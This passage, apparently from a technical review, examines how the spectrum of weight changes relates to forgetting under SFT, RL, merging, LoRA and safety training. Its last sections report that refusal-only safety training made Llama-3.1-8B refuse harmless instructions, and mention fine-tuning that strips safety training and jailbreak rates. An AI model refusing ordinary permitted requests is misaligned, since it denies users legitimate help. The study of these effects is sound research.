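A pattern changes a lot if the old predictions are sensitive to movement along $v_i$ and the new task moves the weights in that direction. The formula therefore combines strength and overlap, as the sum over pairs of modes did for two gradients.

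Hidekel and Raviv tested this on Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10, which divide each dataset's ten classes into five successive tasks. Between one and six patterns accounted for 50–90% of the energy of the forgetting. They measured this concentration across stacked gradients, so it does not imply that any single layer's gradient matrix is low-rank.

The eigenvalues of $K_{AA}$ fall off quickly in most networks, so almost any change in the weights would mainly affect the first few patterns. This could explain the concentration by itself. To rule out this explanation, Hidekel and Raviv compared participation ratios on Split-MNIST, where the maximum possible value was 500.

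| Quantity | Participation ratio | Modes for 90% of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of $K_{AA}$ | 16.5 | 47 |
| Actual forgetting | 1.6 | 4 |
| Forgetting predicted for random errors on task B | 123 | 217 |
| Change in task B's own predictions | 2.2 | 4 |

The forgetting is much more concentrated than the eigenvalues, so spectral decay alone does not explain it. The fair benchmark for the participation ratio is lower than 16.5, because if the weights moved in a single random direction, chance would make some of the overlaps $v_i \cdot d$ larger than others, and the ratio would typically be about 6. The measured value of 1.6 is still well below that.

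The result for random errors is harder to interpret. The inverse of $K_{BB}$ magnifies the parts of the error that are hard for the network to fit. Random errors have many such parts, so fitting them requires large movements in unusual directions, unless the penalty $\lambda$ is large. The concentrated change in task B's own predictions suggests that real errors are easier to fit. The control shows that real errors have structure, but not that the structure is specific to this pair of tasks.

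A shared output layer may be a simple source of this forgetting. While the network learns new classes, every example pushes the scores of those classes up and the scores of the old ones down. The scores on old images shift in much the same way. This would appear as one dominant pattern, and a single pattern did account for 78% of the forgetting on Split-MNIST.

Another experiment by Hidekel and Raviv fits this explanation. They trained a network on the digits 0–4 and then on 5–9. It then classified every image of an old digit as one of the new digits. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, it still did this for 98.7% of old images. But when the choice was limited to the old digits, the EWC network was right 84.4% of the time. It could still tell the old digits apart, but a general shift towards the new digits hid this. Without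 EWC, accuracy on the limited choice was only 29.8%, so the damage went beyond a general shift.

### Where the formula is exact

The formula is exact when the outputs are linear in the trainable weights, the loss is squared error and training converges. A linear output layer on top of a frozen pretrained network meets these conditions. Hidekel and Raviv tested this case on CIFAR-100 with two large pretrained vision models, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, and the cosine between the predicted and actual changes was within about 0.00004 of 1. Because the formula is exact in this case, the result is more a check of the algebra than a test of a theory. With ResNet-18, the cosine was about 0.994, and they attribute the gap to incomplete training.

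When the hidden layers also train, the formula is an approximation. It was accurate for the small networks on Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10, with cosines above 0.99, although a cosine does not measure size. The overall size of $K_{AB}$ was a good predictor of how much forgetting each pair of tasks would cause on Split-MNIST (a rank correlation of 0.88), but a much weaker one on Split-CIFAR-10 (0.36).

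Hidekel and Raviv expect the approximation to weaken when a deep network trains in full, because the network's derivatives change during training. The derivation also assumes a squared-error loss, but language models use cross-entropy. Inaccuracies also accumulate over long sequences of tasks. The formula therefore cannot yet be used to predict how fine-tuning will affect a large language model.

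### Does protecting weight directions work?

Kallel and colleagues reduced forgetting by protecting directions in the weights. Hidekel and Raviv argue that such methods fail when tasks share an output layer, because the vulnerable directions lie in the space of outputs. On Split-MNIST with a shared output layer, final accuracy was 19.8% with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 19.7% with no protection. Penalising changes in the ten or so most vulnerable output patterns raised accuracy to 77.9%. An older method that penalises all changes in old outputs reached 80.3%, but with more forgetting (23.9 points against 11.3).

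They also report that gradient projection memory failed on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with a frozen ResNet-18 and one shared linear output layer. It reached about 10% accuracy, no better than EWC, whereas penalising output changes gave about 40%. They argue that it failed because the directions with high gradient energy in the weights do not match the directions of interference in the outputs.

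That explanation does not fit this experiment well. Gradient projection memory stores directions of the inputs. In a single linear layer, an update orthogonal to all the old inputs leaves every old output unchanged, so the memory would have prevented the interference if it had fully covered those inputs. The 10% figure could mean that the network knows only the last of the ten tasks, or that it knows only the first because the memory has blocked all further learning.

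Accuracy stayed between 9.7% and 10.1% regardless of the share of the energy the memory had to cover, which suggests that the projection was either inactive or blocking nearly everything. It could have been inactive because the original method does not protect task-specific output layers, and the output layer was the only layer trained here. A forgetting figure would distinguish the two cases, but Hidekel and Raviv do not report one for the method.

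Saha and colleagues' results are also evidence against a general failure of gradient projection memory. With a shared output layer, their network averaged 93.9% accuracy on ten scrambled versions of MNIST. Those tasks are easier because they all use the same ten classes, so no new class competes with the old ones. In a harder test, the network learned one digit at a time and had to choose among all the digits so far. It did forget in this setting, but it still reached 70.7%, compared with 10% for EWC and 81.8% for a method that generates and replays old data.

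Penalising changes in outputs is also closer to penalising changes in weights than it sounds. When outputs are linear in the weights, penalising the $i$-th output pattern means penalising $c_i^2 = \sigma_i^2(v_i\cdot d)^2$, which is a penalty on movement along one direction in weight space. EWC can't target a direction that combines several weights, because it penalises each weight separately. If an old task depends only on the sum of two weights, $x + y$, the ideal penalty would leave $x - y$ free, but separate penalties on $x$ and $y$ restrict both the sum and the difference. Consistent with this, Hidekel and Raviv found that EWC put its heaviest penalties on almost exactly the right weights, yet roughly halved both the harmful and the harmless changes. Their results are good evidence against protecting individual weights, but much weaker evidence against protecting directions.

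Differences in the output layer explain most of the remaining disagreement. When Hidekel and Raviv gave each Split-CIFAR-10 task its own output layer, accuracy with EWC rose from under 20% to 88.4%, and even an unprotected network reached 79.2%. Kallel and colleagues' ResNet-18, which benefited most from edge protection, also had separate output layers. Their GPT-2 used one output layer for all tasks, but they froze it after the first task, and edge protection helped only a little. They never applied edge protection to an output layer that later tasks could change, which is the case where Hidekel and Raviv found the worst forgetting.

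## Do narrower weight changes cause more forgetting?

Forgetting depends on the total weight change, which is the sum of all the training steps and can have a very different spectrum from a single gradient. When Sehanobish and Lovering trained a 1.5B model on MATH, successive GRPO steps had a cosine similarity of only 0.04. If $T$ steps of length 1 all have this cosine similarity with one another, the component they share contributes about $0.04\,T^2$ to the squared length of their sum, and everything else contributes about $0.96\,T$. The shared component therefore accounts for about half of the squared length after 25 steps and about 98% after 1,000. This component is a matrix that can have any rank, so the spectrum of the total change has to be measured directly.

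### Reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting under SFT and GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. Both methods used the same prompts. GRPO's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

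A method can appear to forget little just because it has learned little. To account for this, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and older abilities. For the language models, the older abilities included general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. These scores barely moved as GRPO improved performance on the new task, but they fell substantially when SFT reached the same new-task performance, most sharply in mathematics.

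Shenfeld and colleagues explain the gap by how far training moves the model's outputs. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} .$$

This measure is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models. A quadratic function of it explained 71% of the variance in forgetting across the language models and 96% in a small network that classified digits as odd or even. In the small network, SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve.

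Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Removing the wrong answers and keeping the ratio of the correct ones gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, with a divergence from the original distribution of $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$. If SFT instead uses references that always give the rarer correct answer, the resulting model is also always correct, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$.

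Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradients converge to the perfect policy with the least divergence from the new distribution to the old one. Their best predictor of forgetting is the divergence from the old distribution to the new one, which would be infinite in the example because the trained model gives the wrong answers no probability. This difference matters little in the small network, where the theorem's divergence still explained 93% of the variance in forgetting.

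Two experiments support the idea that the target matters more than the loss function. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other experiment, SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting.

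They also tested whether the protection comes from learning from wrong answers. A variant that gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0 forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT. Some similarity between the two reinforcement learning methods is expected, because when a model samples its own answers, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. For each prompt, the two methods therefore have the same expected gradient up to scale.

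### Divergence and curvature

For a small weight change $d$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 d^{\top}Fd$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs on the new task are to weight changes in each direction. The loss on a well-learned old task increases by approximately $\tfrac12 d^{\top}H_B d$, where $H_B$ is the curvature of that loss. The divergence therefore predicts forgetting when the directions that affect the new task's outputs also affect the old task's. Many directions would affect both if the two tasks' layer inputs share a large common component.

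This account fits the general theory, except for one result. In the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues also measured the weight change weighted by the Fisher information on the old task. This measure should predict forgetting even more directly, but it explained only 58% of the variance. The weights may have moved too far for a quadratic approximation to hold, as they did in some of Watts and colleagues' experiments.

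The largest singular value of the weight change also explained 58%, compared with 34% for the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. Both quantities measure the size of the change. Shenfeld and colleagues tested its shape only by checking the exact rank, which was full for every method. A full-rank matrix can still have almost all its energy in one mode, so their results do not rule out that narrowness affects forgetting.

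### Do the pretrained directions rotate?

Kallel and colleagues reduced forgetting by protecting the leading directions of the weights, so a method that naturally leaves those directions alone might also forget less. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR is such a method. They computed the principal angles between each weight matrix's leading singular directions before and after training. These angles are all zero if the two sets of directions span the same space.

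The leading directions rotated only slightly under RLVR and considerably more under SFT. The singular values also changed less under RLVR. One comparison used two models trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base that performed equally well on mathematics. The leading directions also rotated only slightly in agents trained for web search, software engineering and other long tasks.

The explanation Zhu and colleagues offer starts from the small change in outputs. If a step barely changes the outputs, and the outputs are sensitive to the weights that move, then the weights cannot move far. A theorem by Wedin then limits the rotation of the $k$ leading directions:

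$$\sin\theta \;\le\; \frac{\|\Delta W\|_{\mathrm{op}}}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}},$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest singular value of the weight change and the denominator is the gap between two neighbouring singular values of the original weights. If the largest singular value of the change is 0.002 and the gap is 0.1, the directions can rotate by at most about 1.1°.

Under the bound, a small weight change is enough to explain small rotations, so the bound gives no reason to think that RLVR avoids the leading directions. Two models matched on mathematics can still differ in the size of their weight changes, so SFT may rotate the directions more simply because it changes the weights more.

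To show that RLVR does avoid them, Zhu and colleagues looked at individual weights. They called a weight "principal" if it was among the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of its matrix, and found that RLVR changed these weights less often than chance. However, the models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which large numbers are spaced farther apart than small ones. A change of 0.0001 alters a stored weight near 0.02 but is rounded away for one near 0.2. RLVR avoided principal weights more strongly when the researchers excluded the ones with small values, but rounding would also produce this result.

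The same format explains why so many weights appear unchanged after reinforcement learning. In the 14B pair, 68% of weights were unchanged after RLVR and 19% after SFT. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision, performance was the same, but the weights no longer appeared unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues also rotated some layers before training without changing the network's function. The positions of the changed weights then no longer matched those in an ordinary run. This is almost bound to happen, because the same change to the layer falls on different entries after a rotation.

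Their training experiments are better evidence. RLVR learned slowly when they let only the principal half of the weights change. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, gave nearly the same results as training everything. They also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA whose adapters start along the leading directions of the pretrained weights. It did no better than standard LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. These experiments suggest that RLVR does not need the leading directions, but they measured learning, not forgetting.

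### A study that found equal rotation

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, found the opposite about rotation. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, first with SFT and then with PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm. In the matrices they examined, the principal-angle curves for the two stages coincided, rising from about 25–30° to 90°.

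Several differences between the studies could account for this:

- **The choice of directions.** Zhu and colleagues compared the leading directions, while Jin and colleagues describe keeping all of them. In a square matrix, the full set spans the whole space before and after training, so every angle would be zero. In a rectangular matrix, the longer side gives nonzero angles, but they do not describe the leading directions. Principal angles are also sorted from smallest to largest by definition, so a rising curve does not show that the leading directions rotated least.
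- **The starting point.** PPO began from the SFT model. If Jin and colleagues measured the later rotation from the original model, it would include the rotation from SFT, and the curves would almost have to coincide.
- **The size of the SFT stage.** Jin and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and one simple game. Several of the SFT models in the other study learned long reasoning from large datasets, which probably moved the weights much farther.

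The paper is an unfinished draft and does not establish why the curves match. The measurement by Zhu and colleagues is better suited to showing what happens to the main directions.

Jin and colleagues' interventions are more informative than the angles they measured. They tested the models on a variant of the game in which the jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. Llama's success rate on this variant peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT, and rose to 15.4% after PPO. The researchers then restored the original singular directions in the SFT model while keeping its new singular values. Doing this for the top 20% of singular values recovered 70–80% of performance on the variant.

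Restoring every direction would almost recreate the original model, because the singular values had barely changed, so the more useful result is that restoring a fifth of the directions was enough. In the reverse test, giving the PPO model the SFT model's directions lowered Llama's success rate from 16.2% to 10.6%, but Qwen's only from 19.8% to 19.0%. At least in Llama, the directions after the two stages therefore differed enough to affect performance. Two rotations through the same angle can lead to different directions, so two stages can rotate the directions by the same amount and still cause different amounts of forgetting.

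Small rotations do not guarantee little forgetting either. Zhu and colleagues found small rotations in Llama models trained with DPO and SimPO, but in Shenfeld and colleagues' test, models trained with SimPO forgot about as much as those trained with SFT. The two studies used different models and data, and neither measured both rotation and forgetting, but together they give some reason to doubt that rotation alone causes forgetting.

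### One mode can reproduce the gain

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix's change, $\Delta W$, and kept only the top mode. They scaled this mode to match the norm of the whole change and added it to the original weights. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the resulting models averaged 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests.

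This 99% is a ratio of accuracies, so it overstates how much of the improvement the mode reproduces. One 8B model scored 62% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after 5% of training, and 81% at the end. A model at that early stage would already have a ratio of 77%. Still, a ratio near 100% means the single mode reproduces nearly all of the gain.

The direction of the mode also develops steadily. Cai and colleagues extrapolated the top mode of each matrix from checkpoints in the first 40% of a training run that used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% after full training.

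SFT and distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher, did not show this pattern. In online distillation the student writes the answers, and in offline distillation the teacher does. The table compares five methods. Energy shares are the squares of the reported norm shares, and accuracy is measured on MATH-500 relative to each method's fully trained model.

| Method | Average norm of the change | Energy in the top mode | Multiplier for the top mode | Relative accuracy with the top mode only |
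|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 3.7% | 5.2 | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 1.3% | 8.8 | 62% |
| Online distillation | 1.46 | 1.1% | 9.6 | 56% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 0.6% | 13.0 | 2.5% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 1.6% | 7.9 | 1.5% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the norm rises. For SFT, the procedure multiplies a mode by 13 and adds a rank-one change about a thousand times larger than DAPO's. The resulting accuracy is so far below its level before training that the edit must have broken the model. This result is therefore poor evidence that the top mode of an SFT change contains nothing useful.

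Size explains only part of this. Keeping the top 90% of SFT's modes requires almost no rescaling, yet it gave only 47% of the full accuracy. The SFT model seems to need some very small modes. The difference in norms also depends on the training settings, since SFT used a learning rate ten times higher than reinforcement learning did.

### A narrow effect from a broad change

In Cai and colleagues' own measurements, more than 96% of the energy of the DAPO change lies outside the top mode, which conflicts with the idea that reinforcement learning makes a nearly rank-one change. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found the same in other models. One singular value stands out, but the effective rank is substantial and the long tail of smaller singular values holds almost all the energy. They conclude that the top mode would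 be too weak to have much effect without rescaling.

The need for rescaling suggests that other modes also contribute to the gain. Cai and colleagues tested other large modes separately, each scaled up in the same way. These modes were less effective than the top mode but still improved reasoning considerably. Several modes apparently push the model towards the same behaviour, and amplifying one can make up for leaving out the others.

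The behaviour may be simple enough for one mode to produce. The models with only the top mode often open an answer with words such as "Alright" and later reconsider with words such as "Wait". When Cai and colleagues gave the original model the first 20 tokens of such an answer and let it continue, it performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. The original model could evidently already solve many of the problems once it started in the right way.

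A narrow effect can therefore come from a broad change. Even though one mode is enough to reproduce the new skill, training may have made a broad change, and its side effects may extend beyond that mode.

The role of the long tail is less clear. Ye and colleagues argue that the tail cannot be random noise because its singular values decline almost linearly. But the singular values of a large square random matrix also decline almost linearly over most of their range. Rounding to 16 bits could also add small singular values, because it alters each entry separately.

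Their training experiment is better evidence that the tail has a function. Every ten steps of GRPO, they replaced the accumulated weight change with its top mode, discarding the tail. The reward on training problems was much lower than in ordinary training, but accuracy on test problems was nearly as high, so the discarded modes had helped mainly with the training problems. Scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, also fell markedly.

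### Narrow and broad changes of equal size

Ye and colleagues also applied the top-mode edit once, after training, and measured abilities other than mathematics. Because the edit preserves the norm of the weight change, they could compare a narrow and a broad change of the same size from the same training run. Most studies of forgetting lack this comparison. The table gives the results for a 7B model trained with RLVR, apparently from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

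| Test | Original model | Full change | Top mode only, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| SafetyBench | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |

The full change hardly affected the first three scores, while the narrow change lowered them by 3 to 5 points. Each score has an uncertainty of 1 to 2 points, so the individual differences are only moderately reliable. Three other models trained with RLVR also scored lower on most tests when the researchers replaced the full change with the top mode.

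Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller modes maintain the model's general abilities. The table suggests instead that the amplified top mode damages these abilities, since the original model had them without any weight change. The edit amplifies the part of the change that all relevant inputs may share, and it removes modes that could have offset some of its effects. In the linear model, a narrow change does more damage than a broad one of equal norm when its input direction overlaps strongly with the old inputs. These results are consistent with such an overlap, but nobody measured it here.

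The opposite happened with Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1, which was trained with SFT, GRPO and another round of SFT on a teacher's reasoning. Replacing its full weight change with the rescaled top mode raised its SafetyBench score from 45.2 to 66.1 and its MMLU score from 61.5 to 67.8, although instruction following fell by about 3 points. Here, the broad change did more damage than a narrow one of the same norm. Ye and colleagues do not show that the edited model kept its new reasoning ability, so part of the recovery may have come from undoing the training.

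These comparisons show that narrowness has no fixed effect on forgetting, even among weight changes of equal length. The effect of each set of modes on the model depends on how training produced them.

### The largest modes interfere most in model merging

Merging experiments give a more detailed test because they add modes one at a time. In *AdaRank*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) started with eight copies of an image model, each fine-tuned on a different task. They added the weight changes for seven tasks to the original model, then added a single mode from the eighth task and measured the loss on all eight.

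The largest modes helped their own task most, but they often harmed the other tasks by more than they helped. For example, modes from the handwritten digit task also helped with photographed house numbers but harmed texture classification. The pattern was similar in two language models.

To separate size from direction, Lee and colleagues repeated the test with every singular value set to 1, and the harmful modes were spread almost evenly across the spectrum. When a mode is added, the first-order term in the total loss grows in proportion to its singular value, and the second-order term grows with the square. The top modes lay along somewhat more curved directions, but the first-order term dominated. Disagreement was about as common among small modes as among large ones, so large modes did the most harm mainly because their larger singular values amplified it.

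AdaRank learns which modes to keep without using labels, by choosing those that make the merged model's predictions on test images more confident. Keeping the top 16% of modes for every task gave an average accuracy of 68.8%. Accuracy rose to 87.5% when AdaRank could discard modes within that 16%, and to 87.9% when it could choose from all modes. The separate fine-tuned models averaged 90.5%.

Discarding harmful large modes may not fully explain this result, because the method also learned how strongly to apply each task's change in each layer. In a separate test that started from all the modes, merging without either adjustment gave 69.1%, choosing modes alone gave 79.9%, adjusting the strengths alone gave 80.1%, and doing both gave 87.9%. Removing modes and shrinking the changes therefore both help, which fits the conclusion that the size of a mode is a large part of the problem.

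### Removing the bulk can repair a model

Work on repairing fine-tuned models seems to suggest that narrower changes cause less forgetting. DG-Hard (2026) removes the bulk of small singular values, which recovers abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. Similarly, Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 improved after an edit that discarded everything except the top mode.

Both results can hold because one test compares individual modes and the other removes thousands together. Suppose a weight change has one mode with singular value 1 and 2,500 modes with singular value 0.1. If the old task's loss has the same curvature in every direction, each mode does second-order damage in proportion to its squared singular value. The large mode then does 100 times as much damage as any one small mode, but the small modes together do 25 times as much damage as the large one.

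The result is similar for first-order effects with random signs. Each small mode typically has one-tenth the effect of the top mode. Many of these effects cancel, but the typical size of their sum is $0.1 \times \sqrt{2500} = 5$ times the effect of the top mode.

SFT changes can have such a spectrum. In Cai and colleagues' measurements, the top 1% of modes held about 8% of the energy of the SFT change. Removing the other modes would greatly reduce the damage under equal curvature, and it would remove little of the new ability if the large modes carried most of what the model had learned. This condition did not hold for Cai and colleagues' SFT model, which lost more than half its accuracy when they removed only the smallest 10% of modes. Repair methods therefore need to be tested on the new skill as well as the recovered ones.

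The two settings also differ in how close the model starts to a minimum of the loss. A merged model already contains conflicting changes from several tasks, so the gradient of the total loss is not close to zero and large modes can do first-order damage. Before fine-tuning, a pretrained model is closer to a minimum for its old abilities, so the combined second-order damage from a broad change matters more.

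### New dominant directions from low-rank adapters

LoRA limits the rank of the weight change from the start, which can create large modes that were absent from the pretrained weights. If the three largest singular values of a weight matrix are 10, 5 and 3, and an adapter adds a rank-one change of size 6 along input and output directions perpendicular to the existing ones, the new mode becomes the second largest. If the same energy were spread over 100 perpendicular modes, each would have a singular value of 0.6, and the three leading modes would stay the same.

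Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) call such new leading directions "intruder dimensions" in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They found them in models trained with LoRA but not in fully fine-tuned ones. When they reduced the singular values of these directions after training, the model predicted pretraining text better and lost little performance on the new task. This is direct evidence that a few directions with large singular values can cause forgetting.

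Yet LoRA caused less forgetting overall than full fine-tuning in the same study. A low-rank change can do less total damage but concentrate it in a few modes. Models that learned several tasks in sequence with LoRA accumulated intruder dimensions, so the damage can also build up.

Whether an intruder appears depends on the size of the change as well as its rank. A change of norm 6 and rank 8 must have at least one singular value of $6/\sqrt8 \approx 2.1$ or more, while a full-rank change of the same norm in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix could have every singular value below 0.1. Higher-rank adapters can therefore avoid adding a dominant new mode. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments, high-rank adapters with suitable scaling resembled full fine-tuning more closely.

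Whether a change creates an intruder also depends on its direction. A large change along the existing leading directions, which Yu and colleagues found in some layers, strengthens or weakens an existing connection without creating an intruder. It could still cause forgetting, because older abilities may depend on the strength of that connection.

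## Does the narrow gradient of safety training harm other capabilities?

Training a language model to refuse harmful requests is a good test case because the gradient appears to be very narrow and developers have long worried that such training harms the model's other abilities. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured this gradient in *Safety at One Shot*, which studies how to repair models that have lost their safety training.

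### Repair with a single example

Later fine-tuning can undo safety training. Zhang and colleagues started with models that had lost their safety training this way and complied with nearly all harmful requests. They trained each model for ten epochs on a single example, which an algorithm picked from 256 candidates. The example is a question about how to bypass system security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal.

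The share of harmful requests that the models answered fell from 95.5% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 98.5% to 16.4% in Mistral-7B, and from 98.8% to 10.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. All three ended below their original levels of 1.5%, 23.6% and 12.1%.

The choice of training example mattered. Llama-2-7B answered at most 0.3% of harmful requests after training on any one of three refusals of broadly worded requests, but between 0.6% and 16.4% after training on a refusal about a specific topic.

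### How narrow is the safety gradient?

Zhang and colleagues computed the singular values of the safety gradient for the attention and feedforward matrices in every layer of Llama-2-7B. In each layer, a few singular values were large and most were close to zero. The table gives the share of energy in the largest modes for four models.

| Modes counted | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
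|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures probably come from many examples pooled together. A single question and refusal come to a few dozen tokens, so the gradient from one example has at most a few dozen modes, and 100 modes would hold all its energy. In Llama-2, even 1,000 modes do not. If the figures are pooled, the concentration is not simply a result of each example being short. It arises because refusals use the same few phrases and their tokens produce similar errors.

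It is less clear whether safety gradients are unusually narrow. Zhang and colleagues say that safety gradients have the highest energy shares, but they report no other gradient for comparison. Thomas found that between a few and about 20 modes held half of the energy in Pythia's pretraining gradients, which suggests a broader spectrum, but the models and batch sizes were very different.

They also compared the single example's gradient with the average over all 256 examples, using the mean squared cosine between the two sets of output directions. The score was 0.85 to 0.94 in the four models, where 1 means that one set lies entirely within the other. If the averaged gradient has $b$ output directions out of $n$, a smaller random set of directions would score $b/n$ on average, which is 0.5 for 2,048 directions out of 4,096. They do not state how many directions they counted, so the scores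 are hard to interpret. The success of the repair is better evidence that different refusals push the model in similar directions.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the repair needs so few steps, but it does not show that low rank helps. Their bound on the number of steps is proportional to $r\ell/\mu$, where $\ell$ is the largest curvature, $\mu$ measures how steep the loss remains away from its minimum, and $r$ is the trace of a curvature matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue. The standard bound for gradient descent under the same conditions is proportional to $\ell/\mu$. Neither bound depends on the number of weights, and the standard one is never worse because $r$ is at least 1.

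### What the repair does to other abilities

The repair barely affected general ability. A Llama-2-7B model that had learned to write database queries scored 45.78% on MMLU before the repair and 45.76% after it, and its score on the database task stayed at 99.4%. In Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, scores on database queries, school mathematics and dialogue summaries fell by at most 0.3 points.

The repair is also very short, only about ten steps for one example repeated for ten epochs, so this result does not show that a narrow safety gradient is harmless. When Zhang and colleagues used more safety examples, safety hardly improved further, but performance on the database task dropped noticeably.

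A second experiment varied the length of the change directly. Instead of training, they added the leading modes of the safety gradient to the weights, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$:

$$\Delta W = -\alpha\,\eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

About 20 modes were enough to restore safety. With $\alpha$ between 1.0 and 1.2, the model refused harmful requests and still did its task. Above 1.2, task performance fell quickly because the model began to refuse harmless requests too. Since $\alpha$ scales the change without altering the directions or relative sizes of its modes, the same narrow change can damage task performance or leave it intact, depending on its overall size.

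### The alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of general ability during safety training the "alignment tax". *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how large it can be. The researchers trained models on about 4,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Jailbreaks" is the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

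| Training | Jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| All weights, refusals only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| All weights, refusals and general data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, refusals only | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 9.3% means that the model often gave no answer. Mou and colleagues read its outputs and found that it frequently refused harmless instructions. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge is therefore a general shift towards refusing. Hidekel and Raviv saw a similar effect in their digit classifier, where a shift towards the new classes hid what the network had retained about the old ones.

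A narrow gradient can produce such a shift. When every training example ends in a refusal, one mode can raise the probability of refusing any input that has a component along the mode's input direction. Harmful and harmless requests have much in common, and training only on refusals does nothing to keep the model answering the harmless ones. Adding general data helps, but in this experiment it removed most of the safety gain. Two other methods change the direction of the safety step instead.

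### Removing the gradients of general abilities

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, remove from each safety gradient the part that would change the loss on general tasks. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the ordinary training loss on a small set of helpful answers from UltraFeedback, and another on examples from HaluEval, a dataset about truthfulness. In the main DPO runs, each set has 200 examples.
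2. Flatten each gradient into one vector over all the weights, and convert the two vectors into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$.
3. Replace each safety gradient $g$ with $g - (u_1\cdot g)\,u_1 - (u_2\cdot g)\,u_2$.
4. Recompute $u_1$ and $u_2$ every few steps, because they change as the model trains.

With plain gradient descent, the projected step has no first-order effect on the two reference losses. It can still change them through second-order effects, and it can affect any ability that the two datasets do not represent.

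Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answers with safety labels. In the table, StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, IFEval measures instruction following, and SimpleQA measures the accuracy of short factual answers. Higher scores are better throughout. "Averaged" means that the researchers averaged the trained weights with the original ones.

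| Model and training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 0.3 |
| DPO, averaged | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 1.3 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| SFT | 90.5 | 57.3 | 72.0 | 0.8 |
| SFT, averaged | 66.7 | 61.7 | 72.6 | 2.2 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 87.4 | 63.0 | 73.2 | 3.6 |

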